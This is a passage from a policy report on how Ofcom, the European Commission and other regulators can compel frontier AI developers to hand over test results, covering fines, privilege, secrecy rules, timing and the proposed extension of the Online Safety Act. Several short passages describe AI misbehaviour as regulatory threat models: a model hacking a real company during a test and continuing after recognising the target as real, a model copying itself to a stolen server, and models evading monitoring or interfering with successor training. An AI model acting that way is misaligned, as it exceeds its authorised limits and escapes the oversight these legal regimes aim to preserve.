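| Digital Services Act, continued refusal after a binding decision | 5% of average daily turnover for each day | About £2.7 million a day |
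| AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £600 million |
| Australia's Online Safety Act, transparency notices | A$825,000 a day when eSafety questioned the AI companion companies | A$825,000 a day |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for each violation |

The UK's 10%, which looks like the highest rate, applies only to qualifying revenue, roughly the money a company makes worldwide from the regulated service. It exceeds the fixed £18 million only if that revenue is above £180 million. If the developer had no regulated service and only supplied a model to one, its maximum fine would probably be £18 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

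A chatbot's qualifying revenue would be difficult to calculate. A subscription may pay for web search, which the Act covers, along with coding tools and private conversations, which it may not. The company would have to divide the revenue among them, and would have an incentive to assign very little to search.

Meta is challenging the method itself. *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the High Court heard the challenge in October 2026. The court had not ruled by the end of the month. If Meta wins, the court may declare all or part of the revenue regulations unlawful, and Linklaters expects that Ofcom might then have to refund fees while it works out how to remake the regulations.

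Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ignore a simple request for information without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by binding decision, it can also fine the company for not replying. The Commission's daily penalties are the most useful sanction against delay, since 73 days of refusal could cost this developer £200 million.

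Article 101 of the AI Act is the only provision in the table written specifically for access to models. It lets the Commission penalise a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds documents, misleads the Commission or refuses access for an evaluation. It includes no daily penalty, but the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall. Australia's penalties for failing to answer are much lower than the A$49.5 million that a company can face for breaching an industry code or standard. A company with something serious to hide might therefore choose not to answer and accept the lower penalty.

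### Legal privilege and trade secrets

A company can lawfully refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers. Ofcom told 4chan that anyone who withholds privileged material should summarise it and explain why they consider it privileged, and that an email isn't privileged just because a lawyer sent or received it.

AI companies could try to extend this protection by having lawyers run their safety investigations. If a model broke into another company's system, for instance, the developer's law firm might hire the technical experts and receive their report. Under English law, the report could be privileged if its main purpose was to prepare for litigation that the company reasonably expected. The model's transcripts and network logs would not become privileged just because the company gave them to its lawyers. An official should therefore ask for the original records before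 disputing whether the report is privileged.

The Commission accepts fewer claims of this kind. In competition cases, EU courts have refused to protect communications with a company's own in-house lawyers, and the Commission would probably take the same view here. But the courts have held that the Commission cannot make a company admit to an infringement. For example, it can ask what the filter's threshold was on 3 March, but not whether the company broke the law by setting it too high.

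Trade secrets do not justify a refusal under any of the three regimes. When a developer marks parts of its answer as confidential, Ofcom makes the final decision on confidentiality and rarely accepts a claim that covers a whole document. It also sees little need to sign non-disclosure agreements, because the law already restricts what it can reveal.

### Who else can see the answers

Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 sets out that restriction. Ofcom cannot disclose information about a business that is still operating without the business's consent, except for certain purposes. An official who breaks this rule commits a crime and can be imprisoned for up to two years.

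Limits on disclosure could make it difficult for Ofcom to work with the AI Security Institute. Ofcom may disclose information when necessary to carry out its own online safety functions, so it could probably ask the institute to help interpret a search service's test results. Ofcom would need the developer's consent or another legal basis to share the same results for the institute's general research on dangerous capabilities.

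Ofcom faces a similar limit when sharing information with foreign regulators. It can share with those on a government list, which includes eSafety and the European Commission, but only for online safety work like Ofcom's or related criminal cases. The recipient cannot use the information for anything else without Ofcom's consent or a court order. The Commission's online safety officials could therefore be unable to pass a model evaluation from Ofcom to colleagues enforcing the AI Act.

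The public has even less access. Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, wanted to know how the large platforms had influenced Ofcom's rules on illegal content. In January 2025, its lead consultant made a freedom of information request for documents and details of Ofcom's meetings with Meta, X, Google and TikTok. Ofcom released some documents, withheld others, and refused to say whether it held certain information.

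In *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal sided with Ofcom. It held that section 393 covers information that companies give voluntarily as well as under compulsion, and that the information need not be commercially sensitive. Because the exemption is absolute, the tribunal could not weigh it against the public interest. The group behind the challenge told MLex that it intended to appeal (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK's Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech*).

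The ruling should reassure developers that competitors won't see the test results they send to Ofcom. Ofcom reasonably argued that this assurance will make companies more frank. But if Ofcom collected alarming results and did nothing about them, outsiders would struggle to find out. Ofcom can publish non-confidential details when it takes enforcement action, but this doesn't help if it decides not to act.

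### Free speech and companies based in the United States

American companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects them from being forced to disclose information. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that X was likely to win its challenge to parts of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and other controversial material. The judges thought this requirement forced companies to express opinions on political subjects.

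The free speech argument should be weaker against most evaluation requests, because they seek facts, such as how many times a model succeeded at a hacking task. A demand for the company's view of how dangerous its model is would be easier to attack than a demand for its test records. Keeping the answers confidential also helps a regulator. xAI has used both free speech and trade secret arguments against a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued.

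The First Amendment does not bind Ofcom, and a British court could enforce a notice. The amendment would matter if Ofcom had to collect a fine in the United States. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from enforcing the Act against them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, was immune from the suit.

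The judge nevertheless gave 4chan some encouragement. He noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, considers the case over for practical purposes, but his title overstates what Ofcom conceded. Ofcom's chief executive told members of Parliament that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when Ofcom could not recover the money.

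4chan says it has no presence or infrastructure outside the United States, so it has little to lose in Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have London offices, staff and paying customers. Byrne also reports that only four of the about 200 American platforms Ofcom has approached refused to comply, and that all four are his clients. Refusal has so far been rare, even among companies that Ofcom would find difficult to punish.

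A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights and has no British office would be a harder case. Ofcom might be unable to collect a fine, and blocking the developer's website would achieve little once other people had copies of the model. Ofcom could question British companies that use the model, but they would not have the training records.

EU law partly addresses this. The Digital Services Act makes foreign providers appoint a legal representative in the EU, whom the authorities can hold liable. The AI Act makes foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint one to keep documents and deal with the AI Office, although it exempts some open-source models without systemic risk. The UK Act has no such requirement.

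### Whether the answers arrive before the next model

eSafety took 159 days, from 16 October 2025 to 24 March 2026, to get from its notices to the AI companion companies to a published report. By then, the information in the answers was six to nine months old. During those 159 days, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two Opus models was 73 days, and GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after only 29. By the autumn of 2026, leading developers were sometimes releasing new models within weeks of each other.

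The next table compares the time several procedures take with the 73-day gap. The skilled-person figure comes from the earlier example about biological weapons and leaves out the time needed to appoint the expert.

| Procedure | Time | Finished within 73 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | 15 days to answer 4chan's second notice | Yes, if the company answers |
| Remote viewing or inspection without a warrant | At least seven days' notice | Yes |
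| Audit by people Ofcom authorises | At least 28 days' notice, plus the audit | Possibly |
| Skilled person's report | 84 days | No |
| Evidence gathering in an Ofcom investigation | Likely to take at least three months | No |
| Ofcom's fine on 4chan for silence | 125 days after opening the investigation | No |
| eSafety's notices and published report | 159 days | No |
| The Commission's decision against X | 718 days after opening proceedings | No |

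A cooperative company could answer Ofcom's questions and demonstrate its model well before releasing the next one. If a company refused, its model would probably be out of date before Ofcom could impose a fine. A legal challenge could take longer still. The High Court did not rule on the February notices to Meta, TikTok and X until 30 October.

That ruling should make later notices quicker. The judges also held that Ofcom did not have to carry out a full impact assessment for these notices (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). If every notice needed one, Ofcom could hardly keep up with a product that changes every few months.

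An official deciding whether a particular release is safe needs results for that version, preferably before the public can use it. Evidence about the previous model still has some use, because the two may share much of their training data and many of their safeguards, and weaknesses often carry over.

Ofcom's quickest option would be to send a short information notice asking for existing test records, without issuing a draft first, and to give notice of a remote viewing at the same time. It could give the company a week to produce the records, then watch it rerun a few of the tests. If Ofcom suspected a breach and feared that the company would destroy evidence, it could avoid the seven days' notice by getting a warrant. In the EU, the Commission sets the deadline when it demands documents or access under the AI Act, so it could also work within the 73 days if its evaluators were ready.

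Ofcom could save more time by asking in advance. It could send a search provider one notice requiring the risk assessment and supporting tests for each new model within five days of its launch. A company might object that the Act allows repeated requests only at regular intervals, and that model launches are not regular. Ofcom could avoid this argument by asking for monthly updates instead. These would be slightly slower, but Ofcom would still receive the information before most models had been replaced.

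## Extending the existing law or writing a new one

Faster notices would help only with questions Ofcom is already allowed to ask. Many of the other obstacles come from the wording of the Online Safety Act, and since April 2026 British ministers have been able to change much of that wording without passing another Act. In December they began consulting on how to use this power. The power could bring most chatbots under Ofcom's supervision, but it was written to deal with crime, and some of the main worries about frontier models don't involve a crime.

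### The power to amend the Online Safety Act

On 16 February 2026, a month after Ofcom began investigating Grok, the government promised to move quickly to put chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later, ministers added a clause to a criminal justice bill already in the House of Lords. Section 248 of the resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act.

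Section 216A lets the Secretary of State "amend any provision of this Act" if the aim is to reduce the risk that people in the UK will be harmed, either by illegal material that AI has produced or by someone using an AI service for the "commission or facilitation" of a priority offence. An internet service counts as an AI service if any part of it can generate AI content.

Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations. Both Houses must approve a draft of the regulations, but they cannot amend it.

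The regulations can give providers of AI services duties like those that social networks and search engines already have. They can also give Ofcom functions "corresponding or similar" to its existing powers of information gathering and enforcement. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), from the ministers in charge of the bill, specifically mentions information gathering. Ofcom could therefore gain the power to audit the provider of a standalone chatbot or appoint a skilled person to examine it, neither of which it can do today. But Ofcom could use these functions only in relation to what the regulations cover, so their purpose would still be limited.

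Ministers also cannot use section 216A to change the Act's definition of harm as physical or psychological. A cyberattack that cost a company £50 million would not count unless it also hurt people, for example by delaying hospital treatment. If the regulations cover foreign services, they must also require a link with the UK. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a service has such a link if people in the UK can use it and there is a material risk that illegal AI-generated content on it will cause them significant harm. A model that only a company's staff in California can use would not meet this test.

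### The December 2026 consultation

The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 and proposed a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. It was consulting on how to close the gap in the law, not whether to do so, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026).

The range of services is wide. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) mentions image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. These tools would include AI agents, which can browse websites, send messages and run code. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) adds code generators and reports that the government has user-facing services in mind, with some targeted exemptions.

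Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content, and then make this less likely. The maximum fines would be the same as under the existing Act. In its announcement, the government promised that Ofcom would be able to investigate providers, but didn't specify which information powers Ofcom would have. Leaving these powers out would be odd, because Ofcom could hardly check a provider's risk assessment without them.

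The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already published draft regulations.

### Help with a terrorist biological attack

The new power covers this risk well. Schedule 5 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes many terrorism crimes priority offences, including weapons training, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, preparing a terrorist act and using noxious substances. Encouraging or assisting any of these is also a priority offence.

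The reference to "facilitation" in section 216A is especially useful. If the regulations covered only illegal content, Ofcom would have to ask whether a particular answer was illegal, and a chatbot's advice on growing a virus often isn't. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that a service has no duty to act on content that does not meet the definition of illegal content. Criminal law is also hard to apply to a chatbot's answers, because most offences depend on what a person did and intended. Section 216A lets ministers amend the parts of the Act that mention bots, which might solve that problem.

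A duty to reduce the risk of facilitation would avoid much of the difficulty. Ofcom could ask whether the service makes an attack easier to carry out, even if each answer it gives is lawful on its own. Ofcom would then have a good reason to demand studies of how much a model improves a novice's ability to work with dangerous organisms, a demand it would struggle to justify today.

Two gaps remain. Under British law, terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so someone who released a pathogen because of a personal grudge might not be a terrorist. The priority offences in Schedule 5 and the original Schedule 7 also leave out the offences in the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which apply whatever the motive. In practice this may not matter much to an official seeking test results, because a test of whether a model can help a terrorist also shows whether it can help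 anyone else.

The other gap is more serious. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer isn't using an internet service, so the developer may not be providing an AI service as defined in section 216A. The regulations could not easily require the developer to assess what people might do with the model offline.

### Autonomous hacking

Hacking fits less well, because the main hacking offences are not priority offences. When Parliament passed the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Schedule 7 included fraud and foreign interference but nothing from the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main British law against hacking. Schedule 6 covers child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ministers have since added offences on sharing intimate images, cyberflashing and self-harm to Schedule 7, but those additions do not cover hacking.

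An official could sometimes rely on related offences. Making or supplying articles for use in fraud is a priority offence, so Ofcom could ask whether a model will write software that steals bank details. An attack on behalf of a foreign state might be foreign interference, and a politically motivated attack on an electronic system can be terrorism. But if a criminal gang used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, its main crimes would be hacking and blackmail, neither of which is on the original list.

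Ofcom might also be able to treat malicious code as illegal content. Section 216A allows regulations to cover AI-generated content that breaks other criminal laws, and the Act defines content broadly enough to include code. However, an offence that is not on the priority list generally counts only if the victim or intended victim is an individual. Ofcom would therefore have a better case for asking about code that empties someone's bank account than about code that breaks into a power company.

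If ministers added the hacking offences to the list, Ofcom could demand tests of how much a model helps people hack. It would be harder for Ofcom to ask about a model that hacks on its own, because an offence needs a person to commit it. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test, Anthropic's staff thought the target was fictional, and nobody can prosecute a model. Ofcom could argue that a model able to break into a company by itself would also be useful to a criminal, so its hacking scores are still relevant. That argument would not justify asking why the model continued after it had recognised the target as real.

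### A model that escapes its developer's control

This risk falls almost entirely outside the new power. Losing control of a model is not a priority offence, and the people responsible may not have committed any offence. If a model copied itself to a stolen server, the copy would have no provider for Ofcom to regulate.

An experimental model inside a company may not be an AI service either, because the definition requires an internet service, and the company could argue that a model running on its private network is not one. That argument is weaker if staff use the model over the internet, but ministers might still exempt internal tools, as the Act already exempts some user-to-user and search services that businesses provide only for their own use.

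Ofcom could learn a little about loss of control indirectly. If a company offered the public an agent that could send emails and make payments, Ofcom could ask whether the agent reliably follows its instructions, since a criminal might be able to hijack one that doesn't and use it for fraud. But Ofcom would have no reason to ask whether the model tries to avoid monitoring inside the company or interferes with the training of its successor.

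Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* similarly describes the power as applying to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, but only for illegal conduct. For the three risks, the limit to illegal conduct matters more than the limit on which services are covered.

### The amendments an official would need

The table lists six changes that would help Ofcom oversee frontier models and shows whether ministers could make each by regulations or would need a new Act. No court has interpreted section 216A, so some of the answers are uncertain.

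| Change | What it would help Ofcom obtain | Regulations or a new Act? |
|---|---|---|
| New purposes | All four kinds of information, for more risks | Regulations for terrorism, fraud and, after an extra step, hacking. A new Act for loss of control |
| New persons | Test results and training details from more developers | Regulations for standalone chatbots and probably for models supplied online. A new Act for developers with no outside users |
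| Earlier timing | Evaluation results before release | Regulations for the period just before a public launch. A new Act for training and internal use |
| Direct access to models | Tests that Ofcom runs itself, including fine-tuning and study of the internals | Perhaps regulations for ordinary queries. A new Act for anything deeper |
| Incident reporting | Incident records that Ofcom did not know to ask for | Regulations for child abuse material and arguably for other priority offences. A new Act for escapes and stolen weights |
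| Security | Protection for weights and dangerous test results, and permission to share them with specialists | Mostly a new Act |

The extra step for hacking would use an older power, section 222(3) of the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers add priority offences to Schedule 7 by regulations. They used it in November 2024 to make *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, published by BAILII. They used it again for the cyberflashing and self-harm offences, which took effect on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. Because section 216A uses the same definition of a priority offence, adding the hacking offences to the list would also widen what ministers can do about AI.

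But the addition would affect every service under the Act. The government once estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80% of the 25,000 in the UK would have fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum would have to consider whether criminals might use it for hacking. The answer would usually be no and quick to record, but requiring it of every service is a clumsy way to get test results from perhaps ten AI companies.

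The regulations could greatly widen the range of companies covered. A developer that rents its model to a dating app usually does so through an API, which is a service provided over the internet that can generate AI content. On that reading, the developer is the provider of an AI service. Ofcom could then audit the developer directly, instead of asking the app for information it doesn't have. This advantage will be lost if ministers limit the regulations to user-facing services.

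The Act currently gives a new service three months to complete its first illegal content risk assessment. If ministers copied that rule for AI services, a new chatbot could operate without an assessment for longer than the 73 days between two of Anthropic's Opus releases. The regulations should instead require an assessment before launch, just as the Act already requires one before an existing service makes a significant change.

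Ministers could argue that letting Ofcom put its own questions directly to a model is similar to remote viewing, and that the list of what regulations may contain is not exhaustive. A power to fine-tune a copy of the model or read its activations would be much harder to defend. The UK Supreme Court held in 2016 that courts should read a Henry VIII power narrowly if its scope is in doubt. The government also told Parliament in the *Delegated powers memorandum* that this power is "appropriately constrained and predictable", and a developer would quote that in court.

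For incident reporting, section 216A expressly lets ministers extend the duty to report child abuse material. They could argue that a duty to report a user who seems to be planning a terrorist attack would also serve the power's purposes. They would struggle to justify a duty to report stolen model weights, because a thief who runs a stolen copy is not using the company's AI service.

Section 216A applies only to the Online Safety Act, but the restriction on what Ofcom can disclose about companies is in the Communications Act 2003. Ministers would therefore need another legal power or a new Act to let Ofcom give a developer's test results to the AI Security Institute for general research.

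### The case for extending the Act

The government's main argument for using regulations is that they would be faster. In its memorandum, it said they would let it act after a consultation "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". It also said it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill itself.

Extension has not been very quick so far. The government took 295 days to get from its February promise to the consultation, which will last another 49. The EU took much longer to write and enforce a new statute. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. But the Act also covers AI in areas as varied as medical devices and job applications, and a narrower law can be much faster. California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, in September 2025, and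 it took effect three months later, though it gives officials far less access than the AI Act does.

A stronger argument is that Ofcom's procedures already work. Its staff draft notices and check the answers, and the High Court has upheld its use of section 100 against three large companies. A new regulator would have to write its own guidance and probably defend it in court. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped to develop the ideas behind the Act, warned the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November that starting an entirely new regime would discourage companies from complying with the current one and cause further delay. Her warning appears in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that the witnesses had not yet checked. She was talking about online safety in general. A separate law for frontier models would not replace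 the duties on social networks, so her point about compliance applies less to it.

Jeremy Wright, who was Culture Secretary when the government first proposed the law, defended its basic design at the same hearing. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks in general rather than follow a list of dos and don'ts, which Wright argued would be out of date almost as soon as it was written.

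This is a good argument for applying similar duties to AI, since nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. But it also exposes a weakness in section 216A. Although the duties may be general, the power depends heavily on the list of priority offences, which was already out of date for AI when ministers relied on it. The list covers selling a crossbow to someone under 18 but, unless ministers have changed it, not an attack on a hospital's computers.

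### Whether Ofcom would use wider powers

Several people who helped to create the Act think Ofcom has been too cautious with it. Wright told the committee that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, complained that Ofcom had told the committee that platforms have no duty to look for illegal content proactively. Collins believes section 10 of the Act requires them to.

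Woods was more sympathetic, but she had also noticed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on subjects the Act mentions explicitly, such as removing illegal content and checking users' ages. She had expected Ofcom to go beyond these subjects without being explicitly told to.

Ofcom has a reasonable defence. In written evidence quoted in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), it explained that before it decides, it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond. It also said it was looking for ways to work faster.

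Some of the best ways to get information about frontier models depend on bold readings of the Act. For example, an official might argue that "generate" covers training a copy of a model, or that a skilled person can demand a version without safeguards. If Ofcom acts mainly on explicit instructions, it probably won't try these arguments against a developer with a large legal budget. Ministers who want Ofcom to have a power over AI models should therefore state it clearly in the regulations, even if they think the existing wording already covers it.

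### Objections to governing AI by regulation

While the bill was in Parliament, Yan (2026) interviewed several critics of the ministerial power for *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. Woods estimated that this bill and a similar one on children's welfare could add about a third to the Online Safety Act, without the debate that Parliament normally gives new law. Owen Bennett, who used to run Ofcom's international online safety work, worried about public trust. He thought the Act's survival depended on the government being able to say that public opinion had brought it about, and that letting the minister of the day rewrite it would set a worrying precedent.

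Others were less troubled. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, said that the powers were not unlimited because they were tied to specific harms. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, thought parliamentary control would be extremely limited, but noted that the Act already let ministers add offences.

Both sides have a point, but the result is awkward for frontier AI. Ministers can rewrite almost any part of the Act to deal with illegal images from a chatbot, but they cannot require a developer to report that its model has escaped. The limits that make the power more acceptable also exclude much of what an overseer needs to know. Woods predicted this kind of problem. She expected "a partial solution" because the government had to fit its chatbot rules into a bill about crime, although chatbots also raise concerns about addiction and mental health.

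Critics also fear that rushed regulations will be easier to challenge. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told Yan that shortcuts leave holes for companies to exploit. AI companies could argue that a regulation goes beyond section 216A and that Parliament never properly considered it. A new Act would avoid this problem because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, doubts that more amendments will help. He thinks the Act's foundations are badly designed, and compares the proposed fixes to a builder's snagging list of small faults to correct in a new house. Smith did not discuss the plans for AI services, but part of his criticism applies to them. He argues that people should be able to predict what a law requires of them, and that this becomes harder when a regulator or minister keeps adjusting it. A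 developer might not know whether its coding tool counts as facilitating fraud until Ofcom publishes guidance, and by then it could have released several new models.

His other criticism is about the number of services Ofcom would have to regulate. The Act already covers dating apps, online games, review sites and encyclopaedias, as well as the few giant social networks that people usually discuss. Ofcom is still introducing the original duties, and the government is preparing a ban on social media for under-16s. The new AI category could include thousands of small services built on somebody else's model. Ofcom would have to write guidance for all of them, and the handful of frontier developers could easily get less attention than they need.

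Expertise is a problem too. Ofcom knows a lot about moderation and age checks but would have to recruit people who can judge tests of a model's biological or hacking abilities. A new regulator would need the same people, but it could offer them jobs entirely about AI models, while specialists at Ofcom might spend much of their time on companion apps and image generators.

### The EU's separate law for models

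The EU avoided the purpose problem by writing different rules for models and platforms. The Commission enforces both, using similar procedures. Under Article 67 of the Digital Services Act and Article 91 of the AI Act, a request for information must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. Under both laws, the company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. Companies and officials already knew most of these steps from competition law.

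The AI Act differs mainly in what the Commission can investigate. The Act covers all three risks discussed above. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess the risks of chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Because hacking is itself one of these risks, an official can ask how a model performed on a hacking test without having to show that a user might see something illegal.

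Britain could copy this approach in a fairly short Act. The Act could adapt the existing provisions on information notices, skilled persons, audits and penalties, which companies and courts already understand, to a new purpose, such as reducing severe risks from frontier models. It could apply to developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or to developers whose models have abilities above a set level. It would also need new provisions on direct access, incident reports and the security of model weights.

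However, Britain should not copy the EU's choice of when the law starts to apply. Many of the AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market, so lawyers can argue about whether the Act covers internal models. A British law could apply from the start of a large training run, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

### Proposals for evaluators inside AI companies

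Some of the most detailed proposals for a new law come from the industry. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

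Evaluators inside a company would solve several of the problems an Ofcom official faces. They could see internal models before release, watch an incident develop and learn which tests the staff were worried about. They could ask for a document without knowing its name. The waiting period would also give them time to finish their work, which an outside regulator might not have.

Ministers could not introduce this system under section 216A. Ofcom's audit and inspection powers are designed for visitors who come for a particular purpose and then leave, and they cover only premises in the UK, while most frontier training happens in the United States. A British law could require developers to give evaluators access as a condition of offering a model in the UK, but it would have little power over a developer that kept its model in-house and abroad. For those models, the proposal depends mainly on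 American law.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large companies support rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting the rules to the few developers with the most capable models. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also begin to see things as its staff do. The regulator should therefore choose and pay the evaluators, move them between companies, and let them report a concern without the company's approval.

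In Britain, the AI Security Institute is the obvious place to find such evaluators, but giving it compulsory powers would change its relationship with developers. A new Act could leave the institute's voluntary testing alone and give the powers to a separate body, or to Ofcom with a ring-fenced team and budget. Whichever body holds them, the Act should let it exchange information with the others. Otherwise, Ofcom could learn from a chatbot's test results that a model was dangerous and have no lawful way to tell the body that oversees such models.
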